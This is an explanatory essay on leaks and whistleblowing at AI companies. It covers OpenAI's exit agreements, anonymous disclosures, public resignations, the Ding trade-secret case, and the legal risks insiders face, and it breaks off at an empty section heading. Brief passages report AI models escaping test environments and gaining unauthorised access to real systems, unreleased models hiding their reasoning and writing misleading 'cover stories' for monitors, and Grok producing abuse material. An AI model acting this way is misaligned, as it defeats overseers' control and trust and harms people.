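# Whistleblowers and leaks at AI companies, and whether state secrecy will reduce them

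## What counts as a leak, and what counts as whistleblowing

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, keep most of what they know about those systems to themselves. Their employees sometimes pass part of it on. Since at least 2018, people inside these companies have taken concerns about their products to managers, regulators, legislators and journalists, and some risked their jobs or savings to do so. Nearly all of this happened under ordinary commercial confidentiality. In the second half of 2026, the US government began to want some AI research kept secret too, starting with work on breaking encryption, which raised the question of whether insiders will now tell outsiders less.

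Whether state secrecy will reduce leaks depends a good deal on what "leak" means. People use the word for stolen chip designs, a misconfigured website, a complaint to a regulator and a researcher's angry farewell post. These have different causes, and secrecy rules affect them differently.

### Five kinds of disclosure

A *leak* is the release of non-public information to an outsider without the permission of the organisation that holds it. AIWI, an organisation that supports insiders at AI companies, has catalogued a leak that exposed an internal Meta policy allowing chatbots to engage with children "sensually". Scholars of government secrecy tend to define the word more narrowly. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of how the US government treats leaks of national-security information, Pozen (2013) finds no settled definition and uses one with six parts: a targeted disclosure, by a government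 insider, to a member of the press, of information that law or custom keeps confidential, outside any formal process, with an expectation of anonymity. A signed memoir is not a leak under this definition, because its author is named. The anonymity condition matters little for AI companies, because a company loses its secrets whether or not the source is named. Frances Haugen, for example, copied thousands of Facebook's internal research documents and testified to Congress about them under her own name.

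The term *leak* is best kept for intentional disclosures. In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable store, including a draft announcement of a model called Mythos, and blamed "human error" in the set-up of its publishing system, according to Fortune (2026). Days later, the company exposed around 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026). *Accidental exposure* is a better term for both events than *leak*, which headlines used, because nobody had decided to disclose anything. The threat of prison and the promise of legal protection do little to prevent such accidents.

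*Whistleblowing* is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside the organisation or outside. In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's secrecy agreements illegally stopped staff from warning the authorities, as AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts. This definition derives from one Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in 1985, and it does not require anyone to disclose secrets outside the organisation. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes both the 1985 definition and a narrower one, under which a whistleblower must release non-public information outside the normal channels as a moral protest. Under the narrower definition, Shane Jones, who first raised the violent output of a Microsoft image generator inside the company,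 would have become a whistleblower only when he went outside it. The wider definition is more useful for thinking about secrecy, because a rule that stops people talking to reporters may still let them talk to their managers.

*Espionage*, in the traditional sense, is passing secrets to a foreign power or its agents. It can be hard to prove, as the nearest AI example shows. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while founding a business in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A judge later threw out the espionage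 counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant or knew the copying would benefit China's government. The theft counts stood because that offence needs no link to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The name of the main American secrecy law, the Espionage Act of 1917, adds to the confusion because the law covers a wide range of conduct that, as Pozen notes, may look little like spying. Prosecutors have used it against people who talked to newspapers.

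The last category is the *public resignation* that reveals nothing confidential. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a series of posts accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", which reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon was well placed to make this judgement but released no documents. Coxon also said that some people working on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, which is a report of colleagues' beliefs rather than a company secret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, disclosed even less in a February 2026 resignation letter, which warned that "the world is in peril" but did not specify a reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

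This kind of resignation can still break a contract. A person who signs a non-disparagement agreement promises not to criticise a company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one when he left OpenAI in 2024, so he kept the right to criticise the company, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

### Where the categories overlap

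Two questions sort most of these cases: whether the organisation gave permission, and whether the information reveals a danger or a wrong.

| | Reveals a danger or a wrong | Reveals neither |
|---|---|---|
| **With permission** | An employee reports a skipped safety test on the company's own hotline; a company announces that its model broke out of a test environment | A product launch; a story about a coming model that managers plant with a reporter |
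| **Without permission** | An insider gives a reporter the chatbot rules at Meta; staff complain to the SEC about their employer's contracts | An engineer copies chip designs for a new business; an insider tells a reporter the date of a product launch |

Leaks and thefts fill the bottom row, and whistleblowing takes up much of the left-hand column. Disclosures that are both leaks and whistleblowing fall in the bottom-left cell, and most of the public argument about leaks is about these.

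A forecast that "leaks will fall" is therefore not very informative by itself. Suppose insiders at one company make a hundred unauthorised disclosures a year, of which ninety are gossip about products and ten are warnings. A rule that stopped all the gossip would cut leaks by 90% without depriving the public of any warnings, while a rule that stopped all the warnings would cut leaks by only 10%, which would look on a chart like a mild success for openness. Public resignations are not counted as leaks, and they could well rise as leaks fall if people who can no longer safely show evidence settle for saying that they are alarmed.

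It is not always clear whether a disclosure was authorised or whether it reveals a danger. Officials often tacitly approve or tolerate disclosures, and Pozen coins the word "pleak" for those that fall between a leak and an authorised plant. Readers of a story with unnamed sources usually cannot tell which it is. Whether a disclosure reveals a danger is also a matter of judgement. AIWI includes among its whistleblower cases the news that Stargate had completed no data-centre deals six months after its backers announced it as a $500 billion infrastructure commitment. An investor might see that as evidence of a misleading claim, while a competitor would see it as market intelligence.

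### What AI companies keep private

*Model weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its maker. Rival companies, foreign governments and criminals gain most from a copy. Independent researchers could study it, but a member of the public would learn almost nothing from it about whether the company is careful. *Training methods*, and the hardware and software behind them, mainly help competitors. Ding, for example, told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

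Customers and regulators would want to know if a test found that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but the full record of the test might help someone make one. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities and risk classification while limiting such hazards and protecting commercially sensitive material. When a company withholds something, an outsider can't tell which of those two reasons applies.

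The public interest is plainer with *safety incidents*. Users, regulators and other developers who might make the same mistake gain from hearing about them, and so do people suing the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a review showing a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately may establish negligence in a later court case. This gives managers a reason to prefer that nobody writes down what the company knew.

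*Business plans* interest competitors, investors and the staff whose jobs depend on them. *Dealings with governments* are the newest item on the list. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that AI companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and that this stayed secret for months. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it keeps this scrutiny quiet. Voters and legislators benefit from knowing this, but so do foreign intelligence services, and some US officials feared that China could steal the underlying work.

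*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the parties to an agreement could protect disclosures that describe possible violations at a high level, plus whatever an investigator needs to look further, but not transfers of models, data or code. This works well for weights, because a person can report that a test was skipped without handing over the model. It works less well for code-breaking, where one sentence about which cipher is weak, and how, may reveal most of the secret.

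### Who hears it

An insider can tell someone inside the company, a public authority such as a regulator or a legislative committee, or the press and other private parties. For US government secrets, the legal question depends almost entirely on this choice. According to ClearanceJobs (2017), a careers site for people who hold security clearances, the main difference between protected whistleblowing and leaking is who receives the information. A whistleblower goes to officials designated by statute, while a leaker goes to someone without authority to receive the information, such as a reporter. A Defense Department official quoted by ClearanceJobs (2022) applies the rule even to some unclassified material. On that account, a disclosure is unauthorised when it lacks the required clearance, a specific need to know and a lawful government purpose, regardless of whether the information is true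 or important. The Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, agrees at least that classified evidence has to go through secure designated channels, according to VOA.

Opinion on who counts as a whistleblower is more divided than the law. Steve Leonard, a former military strategist writing for ClearanceJobs, argues that good motives are not enough. A whistleblower needs direct knowledge of a specific wrong, should disclose no more than is needed to expose it, and should normally try official channels first. Leonard therefore counts Haugen as a whistleblower and Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013, as a leaker. Freedom Forum's *Leaks and the Media* counts some leakers as whistleblowers if they expose lawbreaking, waste or abuse of authority. Much of this dispute is about whether journalists can act on a report, and Leonard's own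 definition allows that the press sometimes can.

At private companies, whether a report counts as a *protected disclosure* depends on who receives it. The law forbids employers to punish someone for making a protected disclosure. Such punishment, whether dismissal, demotion or lost pay, is called *retaliation*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that these protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, which matters because private companies build most of the models.

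People often take a concern to more than one audience. Of the six cases with named whistleblowers that AIWI has published, four began inside the company, and all six became public. The second figure is partly a selection effect, because a concern that a manager quietly fixes leaves no public record. Outside reviewers invited in by a company are hard to place in this scheme. They are private parties with the company's permission to ask questions, yet *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that employees may still fear that answering would breach their confidentiality agreements.

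### Four degrees of secrecy

The lowest degree of secrecy is *company confidentiality*. Contracts and trade-secret law protect the information, and the company can release it whenever it likes. An employee who talks mainly risks action by the employer, though theft can lead to prison, as Ding's case shows.

The next case is *restraint at a government's request*. Two anonymous sources in a Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research because the NSA asked them to. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was pushing back on accounts of such a request by 8 December. A request does not by itself create a new crime, but it gives the company a second reason to stay silent, since it would rather not annoy a government partner.

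A stricter step is to limit the work to people with *security clearances*, whom the government has background-checked and approved to see classified information. The same sources told Reuters that the NSA is considering this for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Governments often require clearances for private staff who do sensitive government work, but rarely for theoretical science. The rule would reduce the number of people who know about the research, partly because companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or exclude them. It would also give the government leverage over those who remain because, as Pozen explains, courts leave the executive almost complete discretion to revoke a suspected leaker's clearance.

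*Formal classification* is the highest degree. The government marks information as secret because its release could harm national security, and the company's permission is then no longer enough to make a disclosure lawful. On Pozen's reading of the law, almost any deliberate leak of classified information to an unauthorised recipient probably breaks at least one criminal statute. Classification can also cut people off from their own work. One source in Geo News said that the government may classify some non-American cryptographers' own results and bar them from access.

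## How information has left AI companies since 2018

In 2018 Google was supplying machine-learning software to Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme for analysing drone footage. Gizmodo revealed the contract in March, when staff were already arguing about it internally. In April the New York Times published a letter in which thousands of employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out, and about a dozen people later resigned. Google told staff in June that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

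In the same year, Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist, objected to a censored search engine that the company was developing for China. He raised the matter internally before going public, and Google ended the project. AIWI's *Case Studies*, a collection of whistleblowers' histories, records that other employees had acted collectively in support.

Frances Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. The research she had copied included findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. She gave it to the Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress, and revealed her name that October. AIWI credits her with influencing the introduction of the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. She can only have influenced their final text, because the European Commission proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government published its draft in May 2021, months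 before the first documents appeared.

### OpenAI in 2024

Haugen's documents were mostly about social media. The disclosures that most changed how AI companies treat their staff came out of OpenAI in the spring and summer of 2024.

In April of that year OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and accused him of leaking. He was a researcher on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and sent the document to three outside researchers for comment. According to Aschenbrenner, when he asked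 what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner had also written a memo calling the company's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient", and had sent it to board members after a security incident. He says OpenAI told him that this memo was a major reason for his dismissal, while OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to it. The dispute matters because warning the board is a standard form of internal whistleblowing, whereas sending a planning document to outsiders is a leak if the company had not allowed it. Aschenbrenner says that colleagues often shared such drafts. Outsiders cannot tell which act led to his dismissal, and his former colleagues may not have been able to either, so some of them could reasonably have concluded that writing to the board was dangerous.

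Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI the same month, after working on governance and safety there for two years. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he was worried about the company's direction, but did not at first mention the exit agreement he had refused to sign. On 11 May he confirmed the refusal in a comment and added the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million, according to AIWI.

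The agreement barred departing staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI seems to have worked this way since 2017, and the ban on mentioning the agreement does much to explain why the public learned of it only seven years later. AIWI quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's explanation that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so could not talk.

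Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. OpenAI wrote to current and former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

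Kokotajlo therefore put nearly $2 million at risk but, if OpenAI kept its word, lost none of it. Others who had signed the agreements also benefited. AIWI cites an estimate on LessWrong that more than 500 people may have signed, though only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. None of this changed the law, and as Lawfare pointed out at the time, any AI company could still propose an equally broad contract.

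The episode also drew in other people. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after reading the Vox story and represented him and a growing group of colleagues without charge. On 4 June 2024 they published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It had 13 signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They asked the companies to commit to four things:

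- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

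In their final and most far-reaching demand, the letter's signers asked companies to tolerate some leaks as a last resort. The letter itself revealed no secrets.

The list of signers also shows how freely people felt they could speak. Eleven signers came from OpenAI. Five former employees gave their names, while two other former employees and all four current employees stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign openly. He still leads a research team there, and two other signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic.

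OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders would still find it hard to judge how seriously the company took its commitments. Google did not respond to reporters.

The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in July objected to the same contracts. In a letter that the Washington Post obtained, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid anyone from impeding a person's report of a possible securities violation, so the whistleblowers did not have to show that OpenAI's models were dangerous, or even that it had enforced the terms. Worries about what a future model might do are harder to bring under existing law.

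The SEC has not said whether it acted. Five US senators wrote to Altman that month asking him to confirm that OpenAI would drop any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns, and Senator Chuck Grassley sent his own questions in August. In October OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which says staff may report to government agencies. AIWI also traces two pieces of legislation partly to these events: a federal whistleblower bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025, which Congress has not passed, and California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September.

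### A year of anonymous disclosures

People who give their names are a small part of the record. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers March 2025 to February 2026 and draws on 30 selected cases in which insiders spoke without being named. AIWI judged that 16 of them concerned AI safety and published summaries of those. It had first searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70, and narrowed these to cases about AI safety risks or about frontier AI companies. By March 2026 it had published 22 cases, including the 16 anonymous ones and six with named whistleblowers.

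The groups of people behind the anonymous cases varied a good deal in size.

| What came out | Company | Number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| A custom version of ChatGPT for tracing leaks | OpenAI | 1 |
| Rules on how chatbots may talk to children | Meta | 1 |
| Slow progress on the Stargate data centres | OpenAI | 3 |
| Reluctance to publish research on AI's economic harms | OpenAI | 4 |
| A dispute with the Pentagon over military use | Anthropic | 6, including government officials |
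| Sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot | X and xAI | More than half a dozen |
| Shorter safety testing | OpenAI | 8 |
| Use of Grok to monitor federal workers | xAI | Nearly 20, including federal employees |
| Users' requests for child sexual abuse material | xAI | More than 30 |

The largest group was annotation workers, who label and review data for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They told Business Insider that users had asked Grok for child sexual abuse material and that Grok had sometimes produced it. xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the US clearing house for such material, while other companies filed about 67,000 related to AI. People who handle the product every day can make a disclosure like this without a senior researcher's access, and a company may have hundreds of them.

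In most of the 16 cases, private concerns reached the public mainly through the press, including Reuters, the Financial Times, the Washington Post, Business Insider and The Information. This finding partly reflects AIWI's reliance on news articles and other public records, which rarely include confidential reports to regulators.

AIWI says that anonymous disclosures in this single year outnumbered the named cases it documented across nearly a decade. This is true of its collection, but it does not show that leaking has increased, because AIWI selected both sets and has no earlier year of anonymous cases for comparison. It did not ask the companies to confirm anything, and it plans to add more cases. Its summary attributes six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list has seven from OpenAI and six from xAI.

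The list also covers more than leaks from AI companies. A former Pentagon contracting official was the main source for a story about xAI's $200 million defence contract. The entry on OpenAI's subpoenas to its non-profit critics relies mainly on the leaders of those non-profits, who gave their names. Another entry draws on more than 250 interviews that a Wall Street Journal reporter conducted for a book about Altman. The collection is therefore useful for seeing what kinds of things insiders reveal, but unreliable for estimating how many leaks occur each year.

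AIWI's claims about consequences need the same care. It says, for example, that French police raided xAI's offices days after former employees spoke to the Washington Post about Grok's sexualised images. But the interviews may not have prompted the raid. AIWI also says that criminal investigations expanded afterwards, so some were already under way, and police rarely organise a raid within days of a news report. The consequences of two of the cases are easier to check.

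The first example is an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on it in August 2025. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. It allowed "sensual" conversations with children, false medical information if it came with a disclaimer, and some racist arguments. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Questions from Reuters led Meta to remove the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children before the story was published.

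Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies before the end of the month, citing the revelations about Meta. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots. That order is less clearly linked to the leak, because families had already sued other chatbot makers over the deaths of teenagers, and the commission had other reasons to act. AIWI's account of this case is mostly accurate.

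Its account of OpenAI's safety testing holds up less well. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

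AIWI says that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, corroborated the report. When OpenAI released its o3 model days later, METR wrote that it had done its evaluation "in a relatively short time". This supports the claim about outside testers, but METR could not confirm how long OpenAI's own staff had for testing. AIWI also says that the report reshaped debate over the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and prompted scrutiny in Congress, but it names no hearing, letter or inquiry. OpenAI published a new version of the framework four days after the story, but it must have drafted most of it earlier. The new version said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which the eight sources probably would not have wanted. OpenAI defended its shorter tests and did not promise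 longer ones.

The two cases differed partly in their evidence. Reuters had a document that Meta admitted was authentic, and it contained sentences no executive wanted to defend. The Financial Times had eight people's accounts of a testing schedule, and OpenAI could accept most of the facts while disputing what they meant. Almost every voter can see why a chatbot should not flirt with a child, but a week of automated testing may or may not be worse than six months of slower work.

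### Resignations and warnings in 2026

In February 2026 several people left AI companies within days of each other and gave or hinted at their reasons. Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic contained one complaint about the company, that it was hard there "to truly let our values govern our actions". Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay. She objected more specifically to the company's plans for advertising and the potential for ChatGPT to manipulate its users, Entrepreneur reports. Two co-founders of xAI left the same week. The letter and the essay attracted a good deal of coverage, but neither identified a document that a regulator could request or a broken rule it could investigate.

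Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was no more specific, but it had a much larger effect. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He said this showed that he had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

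Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. Such a forecast is unusual for a whistleblower. Haugen and the OpenAI complainants, for example, described things their employers had already done.

Some of those colleagues backed him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that human extinction could come within the next few years. These statements made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

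Company announcements earlier in the summer had also prepared the audience for Coxon's posts. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The posts made those incidents seem more significant, and they would probably have alarmed Congress less a year earlier.

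Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but including a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. But one senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the person making them. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no urgency, and the House had four working days left before the November election.

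The Senate came closest to acting. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. They were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, said the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

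Coxon had more visible success with the companies, at least in what their leaders said. Days after he resigned, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all said AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). A coordinated slowdown faced several obstacles, and President Donald Trump was not interested in forcing one. He called fears about AI a "hoax," and the agreement he signed with the companies in late September relied on voluntary steps.

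Local politicians were more receptive. On 5 October Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing where former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited AI whistleblowers to come forward and was sponsoring a bill to give them a share of any fines resulting from their reports, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. Coxon's resignation had helped bring the companies' staff to a public hearing, but it had not yet led to a law.

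On 24 November a much larger group spoke, this time anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

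Unlike Coxon's posts, this was a leak, because it described unreleased products and private arguments at the companies. It was still rather general, since Mills did not publish test results or say which model had done what. People "familiar with the internal debates" can also include those who work somewhere else. The number of sources makes it unlikely that she just happened to find a few unrepresentative pessimists, but it does not show what share of the staff agreed with them.

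Neither company denied the main claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

### Patterns in the record

Disclosures have brought change fastest when the company could fix the problem alone and someone had the documents. OpenAI backed down a day after Vox published its equity terms, and Meta removed passages on children from its rules before Reuters published its story. Neither company could plausibly claim that the text meant something else. Changes in the law have taken a year or more, where they have happened at all. AIWI finds that all six of its named cases had some effect on the company concerned, but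 it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect and credits only two cases with significantly influencing new legislation.

People who speak under their own names have usually left the company first, or they share opinions rather than documents. Hubinger and Marks stated their own beliefs, as did Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee whom AIWI identifies as an internal critic of the company's subpoenas to non-profits. Evidence from inside tends to come from people the public never identifies, so a company that watches only its prominent critics will miss most of its leaks. OpenAI has searched for unnamed leakers by feeding news stories into a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages.

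The personal consequences have varied. Aschenbrenner lost his job, while Shane Jones, who complained publicly about Microsoft's image generator, still works for Microsoft. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, has won two legal cases, but the dispute, which began in 2021, continues. These outcomes probably look better than the true average because AIWI asked whistleblowers to review and endorse their own stories, which leaves out people who stayed silent out of fear.

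Very little of what has come out would help anyone build or copy a model. Insiders revealed contracts, content rules, test schedules, staffing and their colleagues' fears. All of these can be explained without code, and none has much to do with breaking encryption, where the government's interest in secrecy began. The November report on unreleased models comes closest to what a security agency might want to protect, because it concerns what the most powerful systems can do and how badly their makers control them.

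## What a person who discloses risks: dismissal, lawsuits and prison

People who disclose information from inside an AI company mostly risk their jobs and money. Prison becomes a serious risk if they take secrets for gain, or if the government has classified what they reveal.

### Jobs, contracts and shares

In every US state except Montana, employment is normally *at will*, so a company can dismiss someone at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A company that suspects an engineer of talking to a reporter can fire the engineer without proof, or give some other reason. To challenge the dismissal, the engineer has to find a law against retaliation that covers the disclosure and show that the disclosure led to the dismissal.

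Confidentiality agreements usually still apply after a person leaves the job. A company that can prove a breach can ask a court to order the person to stop talking and can claim damages for its losses. The losses from one news story are hard to measure, but even a person who wins the suit can owe hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees, because American courts normally leave each side to pay its own lawyers.

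For many AI researchers, shares are worth more than salary. The shares vest, or become the employee's property, over several years, and someone who leaves or is fired before then normally loses those that haven't vested. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares this way. Companies can also threaten to take away vested shares, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements until 2024. Former staff who keep vested shares in a private company may be able to sell them only when the company arranges a sale and lets them take part.

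Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can also sue in federal court anyone who reveals a trade secret despite a duty to keep it. The company does not have to show that the person gained anything. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, the court can award additional damages of up to twice the ordinary amount, plus legal fees.

Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's Nevada battery factory who said he was a whistleblower, told Business Insider in 2018 that the company was wasting large amounts of material and putting punctured batteries into cars. Tesla denied it and sued him over trade secrets, at one stage seeking $167 million. In 2020 Tripp agreed to pay $400,000. Even if Tripp had proved he was right about the batteries, that alone would not have defeated the trade-secret claim, because accurate and alarming information can still be a company's trade secret.

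### Theft for gain and the Ding case

Prosecutors have to prove more than a company does when it sues over trade secrets. The U.S. Code has separate provisions for theft of trade secrets and *Economic espionage*. For theft, a person must intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that this will injure the owner. The crime carries up to ten years in prison. For economic espionage, the person must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agents, and the crime carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

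The prosecution of former Google engineer Linwei Ding is the main example from the AI industry. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he started copying files three years after joining the company, when a young Chinese technology firm was courting him. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyers told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. They also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, and that Google and the prosecutors were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law. The jury rejected this defense and convicted him, since copying the files with a plan to profit was enough without proof of a sale.

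In the August ruling that left only the theft counts standing, Judge Vince Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He had also found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. The defence relied on these findings when it asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). It argued that federal sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss.

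Chhabria thought that range was too low for what Ding had done, according to Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

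An insider who warns a reporter about a dangerous model usually knows that the story will injure the company, so that part of the theft offence is easy to prove. But the prosecutor must also prove that the insider intended someone other than the company to benefit economically, and a person who takes no money and has no rival business in mind probably lacks that intent. Selling the story, or betting against the company's shares before it appears, would weaken that defence considerably.

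The espionage offence could in principle apply more widely, because it covers anyone who *knows* that a foreign government will benefit, whatever their motive. Someone who posted a model's weights publicly online in protest might have trouble denying that knowledge. Chhabria's ruling suggests that judges will want firm evidence of what the defendant knew, but it offers little guidance on public release, because Ding kept his copies private.

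### The immunity for confidential reports

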